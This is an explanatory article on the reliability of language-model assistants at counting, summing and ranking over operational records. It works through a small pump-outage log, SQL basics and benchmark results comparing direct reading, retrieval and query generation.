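# Reliability of language-model assistants on superlative and aggregate questions about operational records

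## The questions, the records and the three ways an assistant can answer

Companies keep records of their day-to-day operations, such as maintenance logs, support tickets, orders and sales. To get a figure from those records, people used to write a database query or wait for an analyst to write one. Now they can ask an assistant that runs on a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language), wording the question as they would to a colleague. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts*, the documentation for one such assistant, gives "How many support tickets are still open?" as a typical question. OpenAI added a Data agent to its ChatGPT Work product in September 2026, and according to OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), its users do not have to write queries.

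Some questions are much safer to put to an assistant than others. A good deal depends on how many records go into the answer.

### Records and questions

A record is one row of a table, and it describes one event or thing, such as one outage. A table is a collection of records with the same columns. Here is the outage log of an imaginary site with three pumps:

| Record | Pump | Date | Downtime (minutes) | Cause |
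|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | A | 3 March 2026 | 95 | Seal leak |
| W2 | B | 9 March 2026 | 240 | Motor fault |
| W3 | C | 17 March 2026 | 240 | Power loss |
| W4 | A | 2 April 2026 | 30 | Clogged filter |
| W5 | B | 11 April 2026 | | Motor fault |
| W6 | C | 20 April 2026 | 15 | Sensor fault |
| W7 | A | 6 May 2026 | 130 | Seal leak |
| W8 | A | 6 May 2026 | 130 | Seal leak |

Nobody filled in the downtime for W5. W8 is an accident: somebody entered W7 a second time.

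A lookup question, such as "What caused W4?", can be answered from one record or a few named ones. An aggregate question, such as "How many outages were there in March?", asks for a count, sum, average or similar figure that depends on all matching records. A superlative question asks which record or group ranks highest or lowest on some measure. A comparison question, such as "Was pump A or pump C down for longer in March?", names only two things but also requires every matching record for both.

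*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) has a useful notation for the difference between lookups and aggregate questions. The records are numbered from 1 to *n*, and $v_{ij}$ is the value in record *i* and column *j*, which may be empty. A lookup requires a single $v_{ij}$, while an aggregate question requires the whole set $\{v_{1j}, v_{2j}, \ldots, v_{nj}\}$, usually after some filtering. The paper's example of a superlative is "Who is the youngest candidate?", which requires every CV to answer, although the answer is one name.

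For reliability, "Which Horror movie gets the highest budget?" belongs with the superlatives, because finding the answer requires comparing the budgets of all the horror movies. *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (Wolff and Hulsebos, 2025) follows an earlier benchmark and classes it as a lookup, alongside questions about the description of a single airline. That is reasonable if questions are sorted by the form of the answer, since the answer is in one cell.

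Pump C has only two records, so omitting one can change the answers about it. Without W6, the 15-minute outage, the pump's longest recorded outage is still 240 minutes, but its count drops from two to one and its average rises from 127.5 minutes to 240. Without W3, the longest recorded outage drops from 240 minutes to 15. Neither omission affects the answer to the question about W4.

A missing record makes a count wrong if the count should have included it. It also makes a sum wrong unless its value is zero, and an average wrong unless its value equals the average. A maximum changes only if the missing record alone held the top value, but the error is then of a different kind. In a log of 400 outages, losing one makes the count wrong by a quarter of a percent, which may not matter to anyone, while losing the longest one makes the assistant name a different outage, perhaps on a different pump.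 A lookup of a single outage is unaffected by the loss of any of the other 399 records, and if its own record is missing, there is at least a fair chance that the assistant finds nothing and says so.

Four superlative questions about the log will be useful:

- Which pump had the longest single outage?
- Which pump had the most outages?
- Which pump had the most total downtime?
- Which pump had the highest average downtime per outage?

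Someone who asks "which pump was down longest?" could mean the longest single outage, the largest total or the highest average. This is an open choice, meaning that the question's wording does not settle how to compute the figure. The log is short enough to work through by hand, but two of its outages tie, one has no recorded duration and one appears twice, so all four questions need some care.

### Enough SQL to follow a query

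Most companies keep records like these in relational databases, programs that store tables and run queries in a language called SQL. A few SQL operations cover nearly everything an aggregate or superlative question needs.

The filter `WHERE pump = 'A'` runs first and keeps only pump A's records. `GROUP BY pump` then groups the remaining records by pump, and an aggregate function such as `COUNT`, `SUM`, `AVG` or `MAX` computes one figure for each group. PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions*, a manual page for a widely used free database, explains that `WHERE` acts before the database computes any figures and so controls which records go into them, while a separate keyword, `HAVING`, removes whole groups afterwards.

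If the site also kept a list of pumps and their buildings, a question about downtime per building would need a join of the two tables. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* describes a join as combining rows of one table with rows of another under a rule for which rows to pair. Here the rule would pair rows with the same pump name.

`ORDER BY` sorts rows from smallest to largest by default, according to PostgreSQL's *Sorting Rows*, so a query needs `DESC` to put the largest first. `LIMIT 1` keeps at most one row of the result. Without an `ORDER BY` that fixes the order of the rows, `LIMIT` returns what PostgreSQL's manual calls an unpredictable subset of them.

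SQL represents the blank in W5 as `NULL`, which stands for an unknown value and is different from zero and from an empty piece of text. `NULL` does not count as equal even to another `NULL`, because two unknown values may or may not be the same. According to PostgreSQL's manual, users should therefore search for blanks with `IS NULL`, never `= NULL`.

With those pieces, the question about total downtime looks like this, if the table has the name `outages` and the downtime column the name `downtime_min`:

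```
SELECT pump, SUM(downtime_min) AS total
FROM outages
GROUP BY pump
ORDER BY total DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The database groups the records by pump, adds up the minutes in each group, labels the sums `total`, sorts them from largest to smallest and keeps the top row. It returns pump A with 385 minutes. That sum includes both W7 and W8, because nothing in the query marks them as the same outage.

Answering a superlative question often takes two steps. In PostgreSQL's example table of weather readings, `max(temp_lo)` gives the highest low temperature, 46, but not the city where it was measured. To get the city, the query must then find the row or rows with that low temperature.

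### Direct reading, retrieval and query generation

An assistant can answer the question in three ways, which differ in what the model has in its input and what does the arithmetic.

In direct reading, the assistant puts the records and the question into the model's input as text, and the model works out the answer in text without running any code. In their tests, for example, Wolff and Hulsebos prompted the model with an instruction to answer from the tables that follow, then each table's title and contents, then the question. Pasting spreadsheet rows into a chat window is also direct reading, unless the assistant runs code on them. No database computes the totals, so if the model writes that pump A was down for 385 minutes, it generated that number the same way it generated every other word of the reply. A model's input also has a maximum length, so a large table may not fit. Zhou, Ma and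 colleagues (2026) note in *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of 277 papers, that processing full large tables is often infeasible or ineffective.

With retrieval, the assistant searches the records or documents before the model answers. Ahead of time, it splits them into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. When a question comes in, the assistant computes an embedding for it, finds the closest passages, and passes a fixed number of them to the model, which answers from those alone. Koshorek and colleagues call this number *K* and point out that a question that needs more than *K* sources cannot get a complete answer. *K* can be small in practice. For example, *Analytical search*, a documentation page from the cloud database company Snowflake, gives 10 results as the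 typical limit for one search.

In query generation, the model writes a database query or other code, and a computer runs it on the full data. Microsoft documents the sequence for the data agent in Fabric, its data platform. The agent picks the data source that best fits the question, reads the names and structure of its tables, rephrases the question, and has a tool write a query in SQL or one of two other query languages. The tool checks that the query is well formed and within policy, the agent runs it, and the model puts the result into words. The model's output therefore affects both the query and the final wording, while the database does the adding and ranking. A query that answers a different question will still pass the tool's check if it is well formed and permitted, because the check covers only form and policy.

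In Databricks, "the full data" means all the data the person asking is allowed to see. Databricks runs each query with that person's permissions, including any filters that hide rows, so two colleagues can ask the same question and correctly get different totals.

For tables, the large vendors now offer query generation. Databricks' Genie usually answers by generating a read-only SQL query, and its more thorough mode runs several. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents* describes an assistant that writes SQL for tables, searches documents, and can run Python code for further calculations. OpenAI's Data agent connects to databases from Amazon, Google, Snowflake and others, and also uses semantic layers (maintained definitions of how to compute each business figure). An OpenAI manager described it to Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips the one thing*, as a generalized version of a tool the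 company had first built for its own staff. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) explain in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* that this internal tool has 70,000 datasets to choose from, so it uses retrieval to find descriptions of the right tables and past corrections, then writes SQL to compute the figures. Retrieval doesn't make a total wrong there as long as it finds the right table, because the query still runs over all the rows.

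You can't tell from a product's name how it will answer a particular question. If the site's outages are described in technicians' written reports and not in a table, a Snowflake agent that can search those reports will, in its default setting, answer a question about the most common cause from a small retrieved sample. Snowflake's analytical search instead gathers a much larger set of documents, has a model extract fields such as date and issue type from each, and then counts with SQL. Someone has to switch it on, and most such analyses take two to six minutes. Koshorek and colleagues extract the fields in advance. A model drafts a set of columns from 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions, then fills in one record per document, and later questions become SQL queries on the resulting table. In both designs the arithmetic is correct, but it depends on fields that a model extracted from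 prose.

An assistant can also switch from generating queries to reading records directly in the middle of a conversation. Microsoft's Fabric agent shows at most 25 rows of any result. If a user asks for all of this year's outages and then asks which was the longest, the agent may answer from the 25 rows already in the chat instead of querying the full list. Microsoft recommends starting a new chat in such cases.

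Direct reading alone has become rarer in products for company data, and Microsoft's experience with Excel suggests why. Excel's `COPILOT` function put the contents of chosen cells into a prompt. Microsoft told users to avoid it for numerical calculations and lookups, and to use ordinary formulas instead. The function never left preview, and Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reported that Microsoft would switch it off on 14 September 2026.

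### Wrong answers that look right

If the model misspells `downtime_min` in the query for total downtime, the database returns an error, and the person who asked knows that there is no answer yet. If the model spells everything correctly but leaves out `DESC`, the query runs but puts the smallest total first, and the assistant reports that pump B had the most downtime, 240 minutes. This is a silent wrong answer, meaning one that comes with no error message or other visible sign that it is wrong.

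The failed query causes a delay, while the harm from the report about pump B depends on what the site does in response. A crew may spend two days overhauling pump B before working on pump A, which has twice as many entries in the log. The overhaul is unlikely to expose the mistake, because a newly overhauled pump will probably run well and make the decision look like a good one.

Totals and rankings are also harder to check than lookups, because the reader has to redo the whole calculation rather than open one record, and that calculation is the work the assistant was meant to save. A generated query can be inspected, but only by people who read SQL, and even they may struggle to check it. Xu and colleagues show a statement of more than 180 lines and admit that it is hard to know whether it joins the right tables. Direct reading and retrieval leave less to inspect. They have no step at which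 a database could return an error for a missing record, so the model can nearly always produce an answer of some kind.

Assistants are getting better at repairing visible failures. OpenAI's internal agent, for instance, investigates and tries again when an intermediate result looks wrong, such as when a faulty filter or join returns zero rows. This is an improvement, but it works only on mistakes that leave a trace, and Xu and colleagues list common mistakes that "silently invalidate results", including faulty joins and blanks that nobody allowed for. As visible failures disappear, silent ones make up a larger share of the remaining errors. A user who has not seen an error message for a month will probably trust the next figure more, even if silent errors are as frequent as ever.

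## When the model reads every record itself

To find pump A's total downtime by direct reading, the model has to pick out W1, W4, W7 and W8 from the eight records, read the minutes in each, and add 95, 30, 130 and 130. It should also notice that W8 repeats W7. To count the outages, it does the same search but adds one per record instead of the minutes. To find the longest outage, it has to keep track of the largest value so far and the record it came from, and update both when it finds a larger one. It can track its progress only through the text it writes and the numbers inside its network, and it can make a mistake at any record.

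### How small errors add up

If the model handles each record correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, it handles all $n$ records correctly with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$ and 200 records, $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$, so a model that handles 99% of records correctly gets the exact count only about 13% of the time. To get the count right 95% of the time, it would have to handle about 99.97% of records correctly, or roughly one error in 3,900. The true success rate is slightly above $p^n$, because a missed record and a double-counted one can cancel out. Sums are at least as error-prone, since the model also has to read and add each value.

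A maximum should be much more reliable. The model gets it wrong only if it misses the top record or misreads another record as higher. If the chance of such a misreading is $q$ for each of the other records, the success rate is $p(1-q)^{n-1}$. With $p = 0.99$, $q = 0.001$ and 200 records, it is about 81%. For most records $q$ should be lower still. For example, a model is unlikely to read W6's 15 minutes as more than 240 unless it takes a number from the wrong column.

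Superlatives about groups, such as "which pump had the most outages?", fall in between. They depend on counts, but the counts can be somewhat wrong without changing the winner. *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (Malyi, Shek and Biscaya, 2025) applies language models to the maintenance logs of 25 Portuguese wind farms. In one task, the model read 1,065 logs about power converters, sorted them into 15 kinds of failure and estimated how many logs belonged to each. If it were 99% accurate per log, it would misjudge about 11 of them, so some of the 15 counts would almost certainly be wrong. The most common failure, a malfunctioning breaker, accounted for around 20% of the logs, or about 210. Eleven errors could change which failure ranked first only if the runner-up was within about 20 logs of it. Malyi and colleagues call the outputs inferences that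 experts still have to validate. Human labels can also be unreliable. They cite earlier work in which the failure rates that different expert groups derived from the same data differed by more than 300%.

### Small tables in 2025

Wolff and Hulsebos tested direct reading on tables of different sizes. They started from TQA-Bench, an existing benchmark with questions about several related tables, and cut the tables down to between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, the usual unit for the length of a model's input). The original tables ran from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, but models were already struggling with much less. The five models were four open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in its July 2024 version. By today's standards all of them are old and small, so the levels are history. GPT-4o-mini, generally the best of the five, got these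 shares of its answers right:

| Question type | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup of one entity | 70% | 69% | 64% |
| Top selection (a superlative) | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| Count | 57% | 50% | 32% |
| Average | 40% | 33% | 15% |
| Sum | 38% | 36% | 15% |

The 1,000-token tables are a poor baseline because they must differ from the 2,000-token tables in something besides size. All five models did worse at lookups on the smaller tables, GPT-4o-mini by 28 points.

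The formula $p^n$ predicts a steeper decline than these results show. If doubling the table doubles the number of matching records, each doubling should square the success rate, so counting should fall from 57% to 33% and then to 11%. It fell to 50% and then to 32%. A likely reason is that the test mixes questions with few matching records and questions with many, and the model keeps answering the ones with few correctly as the tables grow.

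Between 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, accuracy on top selection fell by about a quarter, while accuracy on counts fell by almost half. This is roughly what one would expect if finding a maximum is less sensitive than counting to the number of records. But accuracy on top selection was much lower than this would predict. At 4,000 tokens, GPT-4o-mini scored 45% on top selection and 50% on counts, and the other four models also did worse on top selection. Something other than the number of records caused the models to get more than half of the top-selection questions wrong.

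One possible cause is the work required in addition to the comparison. For the question about horror films, the model may first have to connect a table of genres with a table of budgets, then return the name that matches the number it picked. Another possible cause is that guessing helps less, since a count is often a small whole number that a model can get right by luck, while a film title is harder to guess. The published figures do not separate these causes.

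*What Makes a Good Query?* (Watson, Cho and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 369,837 general questions with GPT-4o and found hardly any association between superlative wording and made-up answers. A small test on tables in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, suggests that the difficulty lies instead in searching the whole column. In *TabuLM* (2026), GPT-4o got more than 82% of lookups and more than 70% of comparisons right, but it correctly named the entity with the highest or lowest value in only 7 of 27 cases. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced that to 2 of 27. The sample is tiny, and the model is an older one that had probably seen little Kinyarwanda, but the gap between its accuracy on comparisons and on finding the extreme value in a column is wide.

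Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring method. Wolff and Hulsebos let the models answer freely and had another model judge whether each answer matched the reference. Checked against human labels, the judge accepted 0.8% of the wrong answers and rejected 4.2% of the right ones. TQA-Bench had used multiple choice, which puts the right answer into the prompt. For the open model Qwen2.5 on 8,000-token tables, multiple choice gave scores about 30 points higher for averages and about 60 points higher for subtraction. When it answered freely, the same model was right 8% of the time on averages and 6% on subtraction. People who ask about last month's outages don't supply answer options, so a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how the assistant will do at work.

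They also tested damaged tables, but only on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. To imitate missing values, they deleted one cell that the answer depended on and computed the reference answer as if the cell held zero. Llama's accuracy on sums fell from 16% to 8%, while Qwen's rose from 13% to 16%. Qwen's accuracy on lookups rose from 29% to 43%, perhaps because the judge gave credit when the model declined to answer. The reference answer for averages is debatable, since pump B averages 240 minutes if W5 is left out and 120 if its blank counts as zero. The models mentioned the missing value in 44% to 60% of their answers.

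Duplicate rows lowered accuracy more, and the models mentioned them less often. With duplicates in 2,000-token tables, accuracy on averages dropped from 36% to 17% for Llama and to 20% for Qwen. Llama's accuracy on sums fell from 41% to 20%, while Qwen's hardly changed. The models mentioned the duplicates in only 6% to 27% of their answers, so a reader would usually get a total that included both W7 and W8, with no warning.

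Faulty tables still lead to wrong answers. In *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Plus answered 57.5% of 313 questions correctly, and 64.9% when it was also given a list of data problems found in earlier passes over the table.

### Longer inputs and stronger models

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of questions about a whole collection of texts, and an updated version covers newer models. In the synthetic half, the model gets a long list of short texts, such as news items or app reviews, each with a date and a user ID. It has to categorize each text and then answer a question about all of them. Many of the questions are superlatives, such as which label is the most common, which user has the most texts with a given label, or which date occurs most often. The other half uses transcripts of a Dungeons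 & Dragons show, for which fans had counted the dice rolls and spells by hand.

Labels, dates and user IDs have to match exactly. For a numerical answer $\hat{y}$ when the truth is $y$, the score is $0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$, so an answer that is off by one earns 0.75 and an answer that is off by five earns 0.24. A model that was always off by one would score 75 on the numerical questions without ever giving a correct count. The scores therefore flatter the models somewhat if the reader needs exact figures. On the synthetic half they were:

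| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

At about 90 tokens per news item, the shortest of these inputs holds roughly 85 items and the longest roughly 1,400. In a separate run in *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.4 on the synthetic half, almost the same as the 78.7 average that Bertsch and colleagues report.

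To answer from a table directly, a model has to find the relevant lines and add them up. This remained the bottleneck even when Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each text, which raised the scores of the four models they tried by between 0.8 and 10.9 points. A maintenance table usually has its categories filled in already, but the model still has to do the finding and adding. In the transcripts, questions about frequency, such as the most common type of roll, were the hardest. Answering them requires a count for every type, and when types tie, more than one answer is correct.

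*TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In a controlled experiment, small open models were given all the rows that determined the answer. Adding statistics that a program had computed from the table raised their accuracy by up to 40 points. The models already had the data they needed but had failed to do the calculation.

Accuracy also falls with input length on company documents. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the open model Qwen3-Next-80B correctly answered 92.6% of questions that required counting or comparing across documents when the input was 32,000 tokens long, 80.8% at 128,000 and 59.6% at 200,000.

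GPT-5.2 scored low partly because it often declined to answer. At 256,000 tokens it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave about 37 right answers and 46 wrong ones, and GPT-5.2 gave about 17 right and 15 wrong. GPT-5 ranks higher on the benchmark because refusals earn no credit. Someone who schedules repairs based on the answers might well prefer GPT-5.2, which gave about a third as many wrong ones.

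### Why the count comes out wrong

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which gather information from earlier text through attention, a kind of weighted average. An average over ten identical records is the same as an average over twenty, so the model has to get the count some other way, for example from how much the records reduce the weight on a fixed marker in the text. If, for simplicity, the marker and $n$ records all get equal weight, the marker's share is $1/(n+1)$. Going from 10 records to 11 lowers that share from 0.091 to 0.083, while going from 100 to 101 lowers it only from 0.0099 to 0.0098, a change much more easily lost in noise.

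Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, found signs of this crowding. They scattered records through a long passage, asked open models how many there were, and examined the internal states of two models. In both, the states for neighboring counts lay closer together as the counts grew. When models answered without writing out any reasoning first, median accuracy across 12 groups of models was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty, in passages of only 1,000 tokens. If $p$ were constant, 30% accuracy at ten records would imply 70% at three and 9% at twenty. The actual decline is steeper, as if each record became harder to handle as the number of records grew.

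Crowding does not explain every wrong count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the same 1,300 prompts, each asking for the number of items in a list of 3 to 15. On lists of common words, Qwen2.5-32B was right every time for ten items but only 5% of the time for eleven, where it tended to answer twelve. Gemma 2-27B also drifted from odd to even numbers, while nearly all of Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were too low. If a model's signal for the count gradually grew less precise as lists got longer, the model would not fail at eleven items and recover at twelve.

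They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the count from the model's internal activations just before it answers. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe still gave the right count in 85% to 96% of cases, depending on the model. Probes trained on shuffled counts managed about 7%. So the model usually had the information but failed to turn it into the right number. The probe shows that the count can be read from the activations, but it doesn't prove that the model uses it, and it failed on lists longer than those in its training data. A change to the prompt supports the same interpretation, though. The three models tested this way were right 97% to 100% of the time when the prompt made them list the items before giving the number.

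In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) examined the internal workings of six open models as they counted identical items. Past the length at which a model stopped counting reliably, a readout from its early layers still rose with the true count, though more slowly, while a readout from the last layer fell. No readout gave the exact number at those lengths. According to Dai and Fan, no theoretical result predicts or rules out exact counting at any particular length, although a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can in principle compute far more than one that answers in a single pass.

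Models can also fail to find a maximum when they don't have to connect tables or apply filters. Lall, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Algorithms*, asked Qwen3 models of three sizes for the largest of 100 or 1,000 random whole numbers. They restricted the output to numbers in the list, so every wrong answer was a real entry, just as a wrong answer about outages would name a real pump. The smallest model already struggled with 100 numbers. A knockout tournament made almost no errors, even with 1,000 numbers. In the tournament, the model compared two numbers at a time and a program sent the larger one to the next round, which takes $n-1$ comparisons for $n$ numbers.

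Stronger models have largely overcome this on bare numbers. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, found that almost all of the eight frontier models they tested were perfect at picking the minimum or maximum of a list, at sorting, and at placing a number in the right interval. They instructed the models not to use calculators but could not verify this for the closed ones. If such a model names the wrong pump, it is more likely to have skipped a record, applied the filter wrongly or attached the right number to the wrong pump than to have compared 240 with 130 incorrectly.

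### When longer reasoning helps

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and for counting this often means listing the matching records one at a time. In tests by Shan and colleagues, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model, averaged over passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens with up to 20 records. Their measurements suggest that reasoning helps because the model's attention moves from one record to the next instead of spreading over all of them at once, and its internal state represents the running count much more clearly. In Qwen3-8B, a simple classifier could identify the running count from that state 98% of the time with reasoning, compared with 46% without.

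Listing does not remove the $p^n$ problem, since each step can still fail. Shan and colleagues model listing with the same formula, using a per-step error rate that grows with the length of the passage. With five records to find, listing raised the counting accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 from 73% to 97% in 1,000-token passages. The gain was larger in 20,000-token passages, from 17% to 70%, but 30% of the counts were still wrong.

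Listing also depends on being able to tell the records apart. Dai and Fan had 77 models count strings of identical items with reasoning on and off. Reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens, but the median change in how far a model could count was zero. When all the items look alike, a model cannot match a note such as "40 so far" to a place in the string. Operational records usually have a number or a timestamp, so they should be more like the passages Shan and colleagues used. An export that drops those columns and leaves hundreds of rows reading "sensor fault, 15 minutes" would be more like the identical items.

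Reasoning uses output tokens, which are limited. At ten tokens per record, listing 10,000 records once takes 100,000 tokens, before any checking. On the synthetic half of Oolong at 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit its output limit and returned nothing for 64% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro for 45%. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that did respectably on the game transcripts, scored below random guessing on the synthetic half. In a sample of 2,400 of its reasoning traces, 56% contained no answer. It apparently ran out of output tokens because it tried to label every text before working out which ones mattered.

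More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy, even when there is room for it. Bertsch and colleagues found that high reasoning effort helped GPT-5-nano more than low effort on shorter inputs, but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. At any given input length, Gemini 3 Pro's longer reasoning traces more often ended in wrong answers, perhaps because harder questions lead to both longer traces and more errors. In the maximum-finding test, the two larger models made more errors on lists of 100 numbers when they were allowed to reason.

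Long reasoning matters less for counts and sums than for other calculations. Kreitner and colleagues found that models did very well at addition and averages with or without much reasoning, but that a single multiplication, division or standard deviation could take 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. A model reading the records directly therefore needs much more reasoning to calculate the variability of repair times than their average, though a few lines of code could compute either.

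A builder who turns reasoning on should make sure the software shows an error when the model hits its output limit. An empty reply is inconvenient, but if the software instead takes the last number from the unfinished reasoning trace, the user gets a wrong answer with no sign that anything failed.

### How far the limit has moved

Counting items in short lists is close to solved. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on counting lists of up to 20 items, with three worked examples in the prompt and no reasoning. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter model was right 78% of the time, the 4-billion one 96% and the 9-billion one 100%. Qwen2.5-32B, which had trouble counting eleven words, is larger than any of these and only a few generations older. The worked examples may account for part of the difference.

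The same models are bad at finding an item by its position in a list. When asked for the second-to-last of four letters, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong 27% of the time. A question like "what was the outage before last?" may therefore be risky even for a log of a few lines, if the model has to answer from the order of the rows. Asking for the outage with the second-latest date lets the model use the dates in the records instead.

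Progress on longer inputs has been slow. Dai and Fan measured 205 models, including several from 2026, on strings of identical items. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. The median capacity was 50 items. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 89, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. From the oldest release year to the newest, the median capacity grew 1.6-fold while the median input limit grew about 80-fold, so models now accept tables far longer than any they could count.

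Accuracy also falls suddenly as lists get longer. Under $p^n$ with a constant $p$, it would fall from 80% to 20% as the list became about seven times as long. In these measurements, the drop typically occurred over a range of lengths only a tenth as large as the model's capacity. Near capacity, good accuracy on lists of 300 is therefore no evidence of good accuracy on lists of 350. Capacity also depends on the format. One frontier model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs did. Beyond capacity, wrong answers often look plausible. Two thirds of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were exactly 100 too low, and nothing in a report of 240 outages would make a reader suspect that there were 340.

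A table with distinct rows should be easier to read than a list of identical items, but there is less direct evidence about how the newest models handle tables. *TABVERSE* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 on 700 questions about tables, presented as text or as images. Gemini did best across formats, and accuracy dropped substantially from easy to hard questions. *SleuthBench* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but it gives them Python instead of putting the table in the prompt, on the grounds that language models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell. The studies it cites for that claim date from 2024, and the models have changed a great deal since. Anyone who wants a 2026 model to read operational records directly will have to measure how many it can handle, using similar records in the format the assistant will receive.

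## When the model sees only some of the records

Retrieval avoids most problems with long inputs because it gives the model only a few records. But a count, total or superlative also depends on the records that weren't retrieved, and the model has no information about what they contain.

### What the search ranks by

The model receives the *k* passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding. Some systems add a reranker, a second model that rescores the passages and drops those with the lowest scores.

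Suppose each outage in the example log is one passage. "Pump B, 9 March, 240 minutes, motor fault" and "Pump C, 20 April, 15 minutes, sensor fault" are both similar to "which outage was longest?" because they are about outages. Only the minutes decide the answer, and embeddings represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two candidate answers that differed only in the figure, for example 20% and 5%. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For three-digit whole numbers, such as 240, the average was 50.6%.

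Questions about a fixed threshold are easier than superlatives. A single passage shows whether an outage lasted over 200 minutes, and *NumColBERT* (2026) describes a training method that moves passages meeting such a condition closer to the question. Whether 240 minutes is the longest depends on every other outage, but the assistant computes each passage's embedding from that passage alone. Training could at best make "longest" similar to large numbers in general. Without such training, the word may match a technician's remark that a 30-minute repair took longer than usual just as well.

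### The chance of seeing the right record

If the ranking has nothing to do with downtime, the *k* retrieved records are in effect a random draw from all *N*. The longest outage is then among them with probability

$$\frac{\binom{N-1}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}} = \frac{k}{N}$$

For a log of 400 outages and ten search results, that is 2.5%. An even chance would take 200 results.

In the example log, with *k* = 3, each record has a 3/8 chance of reaching the model. Two outages tie for the longest, W2 and W3, so the chance of seeing at least one of them is higher, about 64%. There are 56 ways to draw three records from eight:

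- In 6 draws the model sees both W2 and W3 and can report the tie.
- In 30 it sees one of them and names pump B or pump C as the sole winner.
- In 20 it sees neither, and in every one of these the longest outage in view belongs to pump A.

For the question "Which pump had the most outages?", pump A leads in 28 of the 56 draws, pump B or C leads in 12, and all three pumps tie in the other 16, with one outage each.

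If each passage holds one record, a count based only on the retrieved passages can't exceed *k*. Even a perfect search for pump A's outages can return only three of its four records, so the total is 255, 290 or 355 minutes instead of 385, depending on which record is missing. The correct total is 255 once the duplicate is removed, but the model would reach it only by luck.

Real searches do better than a random draw when the question contains words that narrow down the records. If only *M* records match and the search ranks all of them first, the chance of retrieving the right one rises to *k*/*M*, or to certainty when *M* is no larger than *k*. "What was pump C's longest outage?" is therefore fairly safe with *k* = 3. A search can also do worse than chance, for example if the report on the longest outage is mostly about a fire and an evacuation.

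A missing record can lead to a wrong answer even when the question involves only two. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about which of two defendants received the longer sentence. The search found both records, but the reranker placed the one with the eight-year sentence too low for it to reach the model. The model named the defendant who received four years, but it warned the reader that the context did not mention the other defendant's sentence. A question about all outages doesn't name the individual records, so it gives the model no cue to mention a missing one.

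### Hotels and World Cups

Koshorek and colleagues measured the effect on 350 invented hotel pages, averaging 596 tokens, with 193 questions that each draw on many pages. One asks for the availability status of the hotel with the most reviews. Because the hotels are invented, a model can't answer from memory: OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, got 5% right without any pages. Another model judged each answer right or wrong against the reference:

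| What the answer was based on | Correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own file-search service | 18% |
| The 40 passages most similar to the question | 33% |
| As many pages as fit in the input | 47% |
| SQL on a table with columns predicted by a model | 52% |
| SQL on a table with hand-made columns | 90% |

The retrieval system split pages into passages of 500 tokens, so the 40 passages it retrieved covered at most 40 hotels, or 11% of the total. It scored well above 11%, probably because many questions concern only the few hotels that share a city or facility. OpenAI's service could search repeatedly, but according to Koshorek and colleagues, the model could not determine when it had found everything.

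Missing records explain only part of the gap to 90%. The pages total about 209,000 tokens, a little more than o3 accepts. In the third row, o3 therefore received most of the hotel pages and still got more than half of the questions wrong. The two SQL systems used GPT-4o, a weaker reasoner, and had the database do the counting and comparing.

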